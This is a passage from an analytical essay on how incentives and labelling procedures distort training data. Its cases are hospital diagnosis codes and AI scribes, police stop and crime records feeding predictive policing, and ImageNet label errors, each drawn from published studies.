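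Some of these gaps are reasonable, since a slightly abnormal result may not matter to the patient, in which case the coding rules would exclude it. But severe results also went uncoded. In Toronto, 2,328 admissions had a severely low platelet count, but only 192 had a code for low platelets of any severity, so at least 92% of the severe cases had no code. The laboratory results are also imperfect. Stanford tested its patients more often, which gave it more chances to find an abnormal result, and the two hospitals used different limits for what counted as abnormal.

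Guo and colleagues mention differences between Canadian and US coding as a possible cause. Payment may play a part, because Canadian hospitals generally rely less on billing for each patient, but the study did not test this. The study did not train a model either, but one trained on Toronto's codes would learn to treat kidney injury as extremely rare and would probably miss many cases at Stanford.

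Coding also varied between wards at the Toronto hospital. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results tended to have more codes. In Toronto this relationship was weak, and for low blood sugar it was almost absent. A model trained on the Toronto codes might learn where staff record a condition instead of which patients have it.

### Replacing human codes with a model's predictions

A model can sometimes improve on the codes it learned from. Yin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*, used records of 894,154 outpatient visits to the US Veterans Health Administration. They trained a neural network on visits from 2018. The network used the clinical notes, drugs, procedures and patients' basic details to predict which of 200 groups of diagnosis codes staff had assigned, and gave every group a score between 0 and 1 for each visit.

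The researchers then trained other models to predict whether a patient would go into hospital or die within 90 days, some using the original codes and others using the network's scores. On visits from 2019, the best model with the original codes had an AUC of about 0.72, and the best with the scores reached 0.78. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who went into hospital or died than to one who did not, so guessing would give 0.5. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the neural network using the original codes correctly flagged 2% of the patients who went into hospital or died, and the one using the scores flagged 9%.

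This doesn't prove the new codes were more accurate. A human code is only a yes or a no, whereas a score of 0.9 instead of 0.6 may also reflect how ill the patient is. The scores also contain information from notes and prescriptions that the original codes lack. Yin and colleagues tested accuracy more directly by asking a physician to review visits where the network and the human coders disagreed most. The physician sided with the network in 68% of cases for ear diseases, 64% for infections and 58% for respiratory diseases. The review covered only these extreme disagreements, so it doesn't show which method was better on an ordinary visit.

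The improvement makes sense if many coding errors are random, since the network can recognise an illness from similar patients whose doctors remembered to enter the code. It could not restore the code for an illness that doctors consistently leave out. The Veterans Health Administration runs its own clinics on a public budget, so the study provides little evidence on whether this method would correct codes that hospitals inflate for payment.

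### Tests as signs of what doctors think

Yin and colleagues used hospital admission and death as outcomes, which are better measures for comparing models because they do not depend on diagnosis codes. But a model can predict such outcomes well by learning from doctors' decisions instead of from the patient's body. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, just knowing that a doctor had ordered one helped predict whether the patient would be alive three years later.

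The researchers then compared how well a test's result and its timing, such as the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test, predicted survival. Timing was the more accurate predictor for 118 of the 174 tests they could compare, probably because doctors order tests at unusual times, or repeat them quickly, when they are worried. A normal result from a blood test at three in the morning may therefore be a worse sign than a slightly abnormal one from a routine check-up.

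Such a model's predictions may only reflect a concern the doctor already has. The model could also fail if the hospital changed its routine. If every patient began having blood tests at three in the morning, the time would no longer be a sign that anyone was worried, but the model would still treat it as a warning.

Staff also order tests for reasons other than concern. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive care patients in the United States. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the analysis found that staff measured blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in White ones. Staff also tested English speakers 8% more often than other patients, perhaps because English speakers found it easier to speak up. A model that uses the number of tests as a sign of illness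 would learn these differences too.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) made a broader argument in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* Moral hazard is the economists' term for using more of a service because insurance pays for it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict strokes after emergency visits. Some of its strongest predictors, such as an earlier stroke or a history of heart disease, made medical sense. Others, including colon cancer screening, accidental injury and sinusitis, were harder to explain as causes of stroke, but they all identify people who go to the doctor.

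The model had learned to predict recorded strokes, and a stroke enters the record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor recognises it. Leaving aside false diagnoses,

P(stroke code) = P(stroke) × P(patient seeks care | stroke) × P(doctor diagnoses it | stroke, patient seeks care)

Suppose two groups both have a 2% risk of stroke, but doctors see and diagnose 90% of the strokes in the first group and 45% in the second. A model trained on these diagnoses would learn a risk of 1.8% for the first group and 0.9% for the second. If a hospital used these predictions to offer preventive treatment, it would favour the people who already got more care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that such a model's predictions reflect the behaviour of patients and doctors as well as biology.

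### When a payment change raises predicted risk

A change in payment can cause the same problem even if patients and doctors behave as before. Suppose 5,000 of a hospital's 100,000 patients have a disease, and coders record every case correctly. Insurers then start paying more for that diagnosis. The next year, 5,000 of 100,000 patients again have the disease, but coders record it for 8,000. A developer trains a model on the second year's codes and calibrates it, which means adjusting its predicted risks to match how often the code appears. The average predicted risk is 8% when the true figure is 5%, so the model overstates average risk by 60%.

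Testing the model on held-back records from the same year might not reveal the problem, because those records would contain the same extra codes. The AUC might not reveal it either. If coders mostly add the disease to borderline cases, the model may still rank patients roughly correctly while overstating their risks. This matters when doctors act on a fixed cut-off. If they offer a drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and the model overstates every risk by 60%, they will offer it to people whose true risk is just over 6%.

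A model from the year before the change would still predict the correct average of 5%. But it would seem to underestimate the disease when compared with the new codes, and a developer who recalibrated it to match them would make its predictions too high.

The additional codes could also be accurate. Perhaps 8,000 patients had the disease all along, and coders recorded only 5,000 until the higher payment made the others worth looking for. The new model would then be right, and the old one would have understated the risk by 37.5%. To find out which happened, the hospital would need to audit a sample of patients, for example by running laboratory tests or reviewing their notes. Researchers have measured how payment changes codes, but the effect on a model's predictions is an inference from how calibration works.

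### AI tools that write the notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and some of these tools also suggest billing codes. If they lead doctors to record more diagnoses, the codes will change even if patients' health has not.

Several studies have found higher billing or more recorded diagnoses among physicians who use AI scribes. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, analysed nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 who adopted an AI scribe billed 5.8% more units of work, and insurers did not reject their claims more often. Some of the increase may have come from seeing more patients, so it does not directly measure a change in coding. The physicians also were not randomly assigned to use the scribes.

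The research company Trilliant Health examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Outpatient visits at all six shifted towards better-paid codes between 2018 and 2024, according to *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement*, from ACDIS, an association of documentation specialists. Digital Health Insights reports that when clinicians at Riverside Health in Virginia used a scribe, they recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit that affect risk scores. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Such increases could raise a model's estimates of how common many illnesses are, especially if its training data cover the years when doctors adopted scribes.

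Insurers and hospitals again disagree about what the increase means. Open Minds' *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports that Blue Cross Blue Shield, a network of US insurers, linked AI coding tools to about $663 million of inpatient spending over three years. In October 2025, Cigna, another insurer, began paying for many mid- and high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the higher code. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls the claims about AI "unsubstantiated" and points to an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code properly. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a Trilliant researcher suggests that doctors had probably been under-coding before, perhaps because they wrote incomplete notes or avoided higher codes for fear of a fraud case.

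The evidence makes it fairly likely that AI scribes raise coding intensity, but it doesn't establish how much of the increase is accurate. UCSF's finding on rejected claims is only weak evidence of accuracy, since an insurer may accept a code because the note supports it, even if the note exaggerates what happened. Measuring accuracy would require comparing notes with the consultations. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that some tools may not keep recordings or transcripts. A reviewer would then have to check the codes against a note that the AI had written.

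## Police records of stops and crimes

Police records affect how commanders and the public judge the police, so officers have an incentive to record what makes them look good. An officer who stops a car records the driver's race, the reason for the stop and whether a search found anything. Supervisors count these entries to see who is productive, and researchers use them to look for racial bias. Crime reports are under similar pressure, because a force that records fewer crimes looks more successful. Some police departments have fed their records into software that predicts crime.

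### Texas troopers who recorded Hispanic drivers as White

Until November 2015, Texas state troopers recorded a driver's race using their own judgment. The state published yearly figures on stops and searches by race, so troopers had reason to expect that someone would check them for bias. In 2015 Sandra Bland, a Black woman, died in a Texas jail after a trooper stopped her for failing to signal a lane change. The director of the state's Department of Public Safety cited the department's figures to rebut accusations of racial profiling. Reporters at the television station KXAN then found that troopers had recorded many minority drivers, mostly Hispanic, as White. According to Collister, in *Finding Errors in Texas Data*, the director told the reporters that they were right and the department was wrong.

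Some wrong entries were honest mistakes, since many people are both Hispanic and White, and a trooper can misjudge a face at night. In *Not so black and white*, Luh (2022) therefore looked for a pattern that honest mistakes should not produce. The data covered nearly 220,000 searches from 2010 to 2015 and included drivers' names and addresses. Luh counted a driver as Hispanic if census data gave the surname more than a 90% chance of being Hispanic and the driver lived either in a ZIP code where over 75% of residents were Hispanic or in a Spanish-speaking country. In about 26% of searches of these drivers, the recorded race did not match.

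Troopers were 2.3 percentage points more likely to record a Hispanic driver as White after a search that found nothing than after one that found something illegal. If they were merely confused, they should have made this mistake equally often in both cases. Luh argues that biased troopers were hiding their failed searches. Few people would read the report of a failed search, whereas a successful one might end up in court, where a judge could notice the wrong race.

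Recording the wrong race for drivers in failed searches distorts the hit-rate test, a common check for bias that compares how often searches of different groups find contraband. Suppose a trooper searches 100 Hispanic drivers and finds contraband on 30, then searches 100 White drivers and finds it on 40. The lower hit rate for Hispanic drivers suggests that the trooper searched them on weaker evidence. If the trooper records 20 of the failed Hispanic searches as White, the Hispanic hit rate becomes 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, and the White rate becomes 40 out of 120, or 33.3%, which suggests bias against White drivers instead.

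Across the whole Texas force, the recorded hit rates were 27.7% for Hispanic drivers and 38.1% for White drivers. When Luh corrected the recorded races, the gap widened from about 10 percentage points to about 15. Among the quarter of troopers with the strongest signs of misrecording, the false entries raised the Hispanic hit rate by about 6 points, enough to make these troopers look unbiased. Luh puts this increase at 17%, but elsewhere gives 17% as the effect of a smaller difference in bias, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

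The evidence of intent is also weaker than the evidence of misrecording. A trooper who finds drugs will often make an arrest and spend longer with the driver's papers, and so may record race more carefully without meaning to hide anything. Some troopers misrecorded their successful searches, the reverse of what Luh's theory predicts. Estimates for individual troopers are also very noisy, because most made few searches. After KXAN's reports, the department told troopers to ask drivers their race, and the recorded Hispanic hit rate of the most suspect troopers fell by about 10 points relative to troopers with no sign of bias. This supports the finding that their earlier records were wrong, but asking drivers would have removed honest mistakes too.

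Luh did not train a model to predict which searches will succeed, but one trained on the old records would overestimate how often searches of Hispanic drivers succeed, whatever the troopers' motives. A department that used it to decide whom to search would have troopers search more of the people they had already been searching without good reason.

### Tickets that matched no court record in Connecticut

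In 2018 an internal Connecticut State Police inquiry found that four troopers had invented traffic stops. According to CT Mirror, they fabricated hundreds of tickets to get better assignments, raises, promotions and specialty vehicles. No driver received these tickets, but they went into the database that the state uses to look for racial profiling.

After reporters exposed the case, researchers at the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project compared that database with the courts' record of tickets. Their 2023 audit covered more than 800,000 infractions from 1,301 troopers between 2014 and 2021. They could not match 25,966 recorded stops to a court record, and said the number of false records might exceed 58,000. The unmatched records were more likely to involve White drivers, while tickets that reached the courts but not the profiling database were more likely to involve Black or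 Hispanic drivers. Both errors made the police look less likely to stop minority drivers than they were.

The governor then appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out how much of this was deliberate. In February 2024 Daly's team concluded that 74 of the 81 active officers flagged by the audit probably had not falsified anything on purpose, but that six troopers and a constable might have. The team blamed most of the discrepancies on carelessness, dispatchers' mistakes and faulty equipment, and found no evidence that any officer had tried to skew the racial figures. It also found that senior officers had ignored signs of a wider problem in 2018 and had failed to train troopers properly (CT Examiner, *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data*, 2024). Federal prosecutors closed their own inquiry later that year (Connecticut Public, 2024).

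Daly's figure is an incomplete count of deliberate errors. The team relied on the State Police's reconciliation of the records and did not investigate whether officers had deliberately left stops out. It also had limited ability to assess retired troopers. The governor's office dismissed that criticism in a reply to Government Technology. But even if all but seven of the officers were honest, the records would still be skewed, because honest mistakes can be systematic.

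### Crimes that officers leave out

Officers can also distort records by leaving crimes out. In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects the police in England and Wales, sampled reports of crime at all 43 forces. Its staff listened to calls and read logs to check whether officers had recorded crimes as the rules required. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimates that the police failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. They missed 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences, but only 11% of burglaries. The inspectors found little sign of over-recording that would offset these omissions.

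These differences can change which places look dangerous. Suppose people in each of two districts report 1,000 crimes. In the first district, 900 are burglaries and 100 are violent, and in the second those numbers are reversed. At the 2014 recording rates, the first district would have 868 recorded crimes and the second 692. Software that ranked districts by recorded crime would direct patrols away from the second district, even though it has more violent crime.

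Whether a crime entered the record also depended on who received the report. Dedicated crime-recording centres recorded 98% of the crimes they should have, call-handling centres 81%, and specialist units that kept cases on separate computer systems 55%. In one of these specialist-unit cases, a child told a teacher that his father had hit him. The police logged this on a separate system, failed to find the family and closed the case without recording a crime. At another force, a woman's bag, money and phone had gone missing. An inspector watched a clerk tell her that nobody would record a crime unless she could give the phone's serial number, which no rule required.

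Targets and workload probably explain part of the shortfall, though the inspectors could not say how much. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* reports a survey in which 39% of the 8,600 staff who made recording decisions said that performance and other pressures distorted those decisions. Some forces admitted that chasing targets had affected their records in the past. In the police chiefs' reply, NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), the chief constable responsible for crime recording also cited workload and target culture as causes. But few people offered firm evidence of manipulation, and the inspectors mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules.

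Recording has improved since then. The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, returns to each force every three to five years, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation. The regulator's *Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics* found "significant improvements" by 2024. The BBC's *More than 280,000 crimes unrecorded last year, watchdog finds* reports that the estimate of unrecorded crimes has fallen to just over 280,000 a year. However, HMICFRS's *How effectively do police record crime?* still finds problems with how forces record violent crime, including harassment, stalking and controlling behaviour. Police Professional's *Improvements in how forces are recording crime, but too many left unrecorded* reports that these three offences make up 37.9% of unrecorded violent crime.

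As with hospital codes after a payment change, a model trained on several years of this data could treat more complete recording as a rise in violence, especially in the police forces that have done the most to correct their records.

### Recording errors and where police look

HMIC's inspectors could check only crimes that someone had reported to the police. Police never learn of many other crimes, so those never enter the records. How many they learn of depends partly on where officers spend their time. Patrol location matters most for offences such as drug possession, which rarely have a victim who calls the police. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year. Police learn of 40% in the district they patrol heavily and 20% in the other, and they record 81% of what they learn in both. The records show 324 offences in the first district and 162 in the second. If police recorded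 every offence they learned of, the numbers would rise to 400 and 200, and the first district would still seem to have twice as much drug crime. An audit of officers' paperwork can't correct this, because every entry may be accurate.

Both kinds of distortion can reach predictive policing systems, which use past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed such systems while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or otherwise unlawful policing. The link was clearest in Chicago, where data from that period went into the police's list of people at risk of being involved in a shooting. They judged the risk of such data being used to be extremely high in New Orleans, but could not assess it in Maricopa County,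 Arizona, because the authorities had disclosed too little. They did not measure how much the data changed the systems' predictions.

Lum and Isaac tried to measure that in a simulation for *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They took an algorithm published by researchers linked to PredPol, then a leading seller of predictive policing software, and ran it on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national survey on drug use with a model of the city's population. Their estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. The drug crimes in police records were mainly in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, areas with mostly non-White and poorer residents, where drug arrests were about 200 times as common as elsewhere.

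The algorithm would have sent police to the areas they already knew. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although drug use in the two groups was about the same in the survey. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the targeted places, and added those crimes to the data. With the new data, the algorithm rated crime in those places as even more likely.

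The comparison is imperfect because the survey measured drug use, while police records also reflect dealing and use in public, which neighbours may complain about. Oakland's police were not using the software, so the result describes what the algorithm would do with these records.

### Feedback as an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained this feedback mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Their model treats police records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district and one ball for each recorded crime. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send a patrol to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes that district slightly more likely to get the next patrol.

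Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either one has a 50% chance of finding crime. The records start with six crimes in A and four in B, either by chance or because of past policing.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes on record | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of getting today's patrol | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that a patrol there finds a crime | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a new record today | 30% | 20% |

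New records arrive in the same 3 to 2 ratio as the old ones, so on average A keeps 60% of the patrols however long the process runs, and collecting more data never shows that the districts are equal. Individual runs vary a good deal because an early streak of finds in one district brings more patrols there. From this starting point, A has about a 27% chance of getting more than 70% of the patrols in the long run, and B has about a 25% chance of getting the majority.

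A real difference in crime makes the problem worse. If patrols find crime 50% of the time in A and 45% of the time in B, A should get slightly more attention. But Ensign and colleagues prove that almost all patrols will eventually go to A, because its small advantage compounds with each round in what they call a runaway feedback loop.

Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, and to discard more of them in places where patrols were likely to go anyway. With two districts, the police keep a find from A with a probability equal to B's share of the records, and the reverse for B. In the example they would keep 40% of finds in A and 60% in B:

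A: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

B: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Each district now has a 12% chance of a new record. After 90 new records, A would have on average 51 of the 100 balls, and its early lead would hardly matter. If patrols were twice as likely to find crime in A as in B, new records would arrive at twice the rate in A, and eventually two-thirds of patrols would go to A and one-third to B. The method needs only the records and each district's chance of getting a patrol, so a police department could apply it without changing the prediction software.

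The correction requires knowing that chance, which is difficult if officers ignore the software's advice. The model also leaves out deterrence. A patrol that prevents crimes would leave fewer to find, which would weaken the loop. The correction also doesn't fix officers' mistaken entries or account for crimes that residents never report.

Residents can report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports reduce runaway feedback but do not remove it. The reports can also introduce their own bias. If the two districts again have equal crime, but residents of A are twice as likely to report it, the uncorrected system will settle with two-thirds of its patrols in A. *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated this problem using survey data from Bogotá. Even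 when the software learned only from victims' reports, it underestimated crime in places where victims seldom went to the police.

### What happened when police used the software

PredPol's main reply to its critics was that its software does not predict drug crime or use arrests. It uses the type, place and time of reported crimes such as burglary and car theft. That is a good answer to the Oakland simulation in particular, because victims usually report a stolen car, if only for the insurance, but it doesn't answer the Bogotá study.

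Two of the company's co-founders also helped to run a randomised trial in Los Angeles. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler compared days when patrols followed the algorithm with days when they followed human crime analysts. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. This suggests that the algorithm added little bias beyond any in the analysts' own predictions. But the analysts also worked from police records, so a bias in those records could have affected arrests equally on both sets of days.

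In 2021 journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo analysed millions of PredPol's crime predictions for dozens of US police departments. They found that the neighbourhoods it targeted most tended to have more Black, Latino and low-income residents. PredPol called the data incomplete and erroneous, and said its predictions were based on crimes reported by victims. The journalists had no independent measure of crime, so they couldn't separate bias in the predictions from real differences in crime between neighbourhoods.

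Predictions appear to have shaped later police records in Chicago. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied 426 people whom an early version of the city's list had marked as likely to be involved in gun violence. They were no more likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who were not on the list, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers think officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, the predictions helped produce arrest records that a later version might learn from. No published study appears to have followed the full loop in a system that police were using, from biased records to patrols to new records and new predictions.

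Several of the best-known systems have closed. Chicago retired its list in 2019. Los Angeles, citing its budget, dropped PredPol in 2020. The company, renamed Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023. The Markup found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a crime that people later reported.

The approach itself has survived. SoundThinking, which sells a patrol-planning program called ResourceRouter, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired some of its patents. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used software to predict where crime would happen. Police chiefs replied that the public would expect them to concentrate patrols where people report the most crime.

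## ImageNet labels confirmed by crowdworkers

The wording of the question shown to crowdworkers was enough to distort the labels in ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, even though the workers had no arrest figures or hospital bills to protect. ImageNet became the basis of an annual contest in 2010, and more than fifty institutions took part, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, a turning point for deep learning. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and researchers came to treat that rate as a measure of progress in computer vision. Errors in the labels could therefore affect both what models learned and how good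 they seemed.

### One category at a time

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators made the labels. They took category names from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and entered them into image search engines. The category they searched for became each photograph's proposed label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw a grid of photographs with the name and description of one category, and selected every photograph that contained it, under instructions to ignore other objects. If a convincing majority selected a photograph, it entered the dataset with that category as its only label.

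*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph that contains a desk, a monitor, a keyboard, a mouse, a desktop computer, a lamp and a studio couch. Each is an ImageNet category, but the label is "monitor", so a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong. The photograph presumably turned up in a search for monitors, and the workers rightly agreed that it contained one. If it had turned up in a search for desks, they would probably have agreed to that too, and the label would be "desk". Even a unanimous vote would show only that the picture contains a monitor, not that "monitor" describes it better than the other six names.

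The procedure also let through plain mistakes, because workers did not know what the other categories were. One photograph of a school bus is labeled "passenger car", which seems reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that "school bus" is a separate category. ImageNet also has 24 breeds of terrier, which few people can tell apart. If the search engine returned the wrong breed, most workers would probably accept it. Collecting more votes would not correct systematic errors like these.

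### What workers chose when they saw the alternatives

Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each category. For each photograph, they listed the original label and the top five predictions of ten models, then asked workers ImageNet's original question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original. Workers often accepted several labels even when they saw only one object.

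The researchers then showed new workers the most popular labels side by side and asked them to choose one label for each object and say which object was the main one. These workers settled on far fewer labels than the first group had accepted. More than a fifth of the photographs, 2,156 in all, contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that did not match the original label. The study did not randomly assign workers to the two labelling screens, as researchers have since done for text, and the second group saw a list that the first had already shortened. But it does show that people would not have chosen many of the original labels.

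### Whether higher scores meant better recognition

Beyer and colleagues reassessed the labels of all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They kept the original label wherever six models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 photographs for people to check. Five raters judged each of these, seeing up to eight possible labels at once, and a statistical model of the raters' errors combined their answers. A model's prediction then counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

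Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Part of the difference could come from changes like answering "monitor" instead of "desk" for the photograph above, which raises a model's score on the old labels but not on the new ones. Later gains still reflected better recognition, but the improvement was smaller than scores on the old labels suggested.

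Two models scored about 90.5% on the new labels, slightly above the original labels' 90.0%. One of the models was used to help propose the candidate labels, which may have favoured it, but the other was not.

A year earlier, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had tested models on 10,000 new photographs. They collected these from the image-hosting site Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also used, and repeated the original labelling procedure with new workers. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is good evidence that researchers had not simply tuned their models to the old photographs, but weaker evidence that the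 models had become better at recognising objects, because a model that had learned the quirks of the labelling procedure would have an advantage on both tests.

### How noisy votes made the new test harder

The size of the drop depended on how Recht and colleagues used the workers' votes. They showed each candidate photograph to at least ten workers and calculated its selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it. They then used different rules to build three test sets from the same candidates.

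| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the highest in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed incorrect images from all three sets by hand, but accuracy still varied by about 14 points. They used the first set for their main results because its average was closest to the original set's 71%.

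Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select a photograph. Suppose the candidates include 900 unclear photographs, which 60% of all workers would select, and 100 clear ones, which 90% would select. On average, about 36 of the unclear photographs and 39 of the clear ones will get exactly nine votes out of ten. A researcher looking for photographs that 90% of workers would select would accept both kinds, so nearly half of those chosen would be unclear. In the original dataset, where the creators had already removed most of the unclear photographs, nearly all those with nine votes would be clear. The random errors in the votes don't cancel out, because the researcher is choosing photographs whose votes happened to come out high.

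Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes for each photograph. Workers selected the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, although the new ones had seemed slightly clearer in the earlier votes. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that accuracy dropped by an average of 3.6 points instead of 11.7, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, and they could not explain the remaining drop.

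*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the original drop to the new set having more photographs with several valid labels. The two explanations may overlap, because workers may be less likely to select an object in a cluttered scene.

### Did the models learn the labelling quirks?

Some of the models' answers were marked wrong even though they were correct. In the study by Tsipras and colleagues, models scored at least 10 points lower on photographs with several objects, but this gap almost vanished when the researchers accepted the name of any object in the picture. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found that nearly half of the best models' remaining apparent mistakes were correct answers. These results show that the models' scores were too low, but they don't show that the models had learned anything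 wrong.

To show that models learned the labels' quirks, researchers need cases where a model matches an arbitrary label more often than object recognition alone would allow. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the original label if it recognised everything in a photograph and picked one of the valid names at random. For photographs labelled "desktop computer", it would match about 30% of the time, because most also showed a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two leading models matched the label 71.1% of the time, so they had apparently learned which of the valid names the label was likely to be.

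Tsipras and colleagues found that models predicted the ImageNet label much better than chance even on photographs where workers had chosen a different main object. The models were therefore not just learning to name the main object, which could have been harmless. Photographs labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose "military uniform" is more prominent. A search for uniforms will find few of these helmets, so a model can score well by answering "pickelhaube" whenever the helmet is visible, even if most people would describe the picture differently.

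Models may also have learned outright errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a ResNet-50 model to flag 5,440 ImageNet photographs with doubtful labels, and showed each photograph to five crowdworkers. Fewer than three workers confirmed the original label for 2,916 of the photographs. For 1,428 of those 2,916, most workers preferred the label the model had suggested.

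Correcting the errors left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 photographs whose labels were corrected. On those photographs, NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The models had not trained on these photographs, so NASNet's success in matching the wrong labels suggests that it had learned a pattern of errors. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. Researchers may also have favoured designs for large models that happened to match the errors in the test. The reversal is probably exaggerated, because the corrected labels were ResNet-50's suggestions, which would favour similar models such as ResNet-18.

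*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by having trained annotators relabel the photographs in 625 categories. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, was the most accurate overall. When the original label was right and the photograph had one valid label, EVA-02 scored 96.4%, against 71.1% for InternVL3.5, a general-purpose image-and-text model. On 1,894 similar photographs where the annotators rejected the original label, EVA-02 scored 26.8% and InternVL3.5 scored 39.0%. The annotators saw suggestions from AI models, and some of their corrections may be wrong, which would penalise EVA-02 for correct answers. Still, this reversal is strong evidence that models trained on ImageNet's labels reproduce some of its errors.

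Label errors can also harm training. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for ten times as long on the original labels, its score on those labels hardly changed, but its score on the reassessed labels fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. After they removed the training photographs whose labels a stronger model contradicted, about 10% of the total, the same long training produced a score of 83.3% on the reassessed labels. The score on the original labels improved too, which suggests that many of the removed errors were random, since removing labeling quirks that also appear in the test set would probably have lowered that score.

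### Finding and correcting wrong labels

Developers still look for label errors by checking where models disagree with the labels, but this misses many errors. A model trained on the labels is unlikely to flag a mistake that occurs throughout them. When experts reviewed a sample of the photographs that Northcutt and colleagues had not flagged, they judged 16% to be mislabelled, over half because a second label was also valid. This raised the estimated error rate from about 6% to nearly 20%. On the flagged photographs that both groups reviewed, crowdworkers spent an average of 5 seconds per photograph and experts 67, but both found problems with about 42% of the labels, so haste does not seem to have been the main problem in the checking.

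A slower method is to relabel the images from scratch, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) did for the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Their seven trained annotators studied related categories together, drew a box around each object that stood out, and could accept or reject suggestions from AI models. The researchers found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any ImageNet category. With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by only 0.05, so the old labels had made general-purpose models look worse than they were.

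The researchers had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but they had to keep revising the rules as they came across cases they hadn't foreseen. AI suggestions helped with some of these cases. When Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck difficult photographs where GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs, the annotators adopted its label or added it to their own about half the time. But a wrong definition in the annotators' guide would still affect every photograph in that category.

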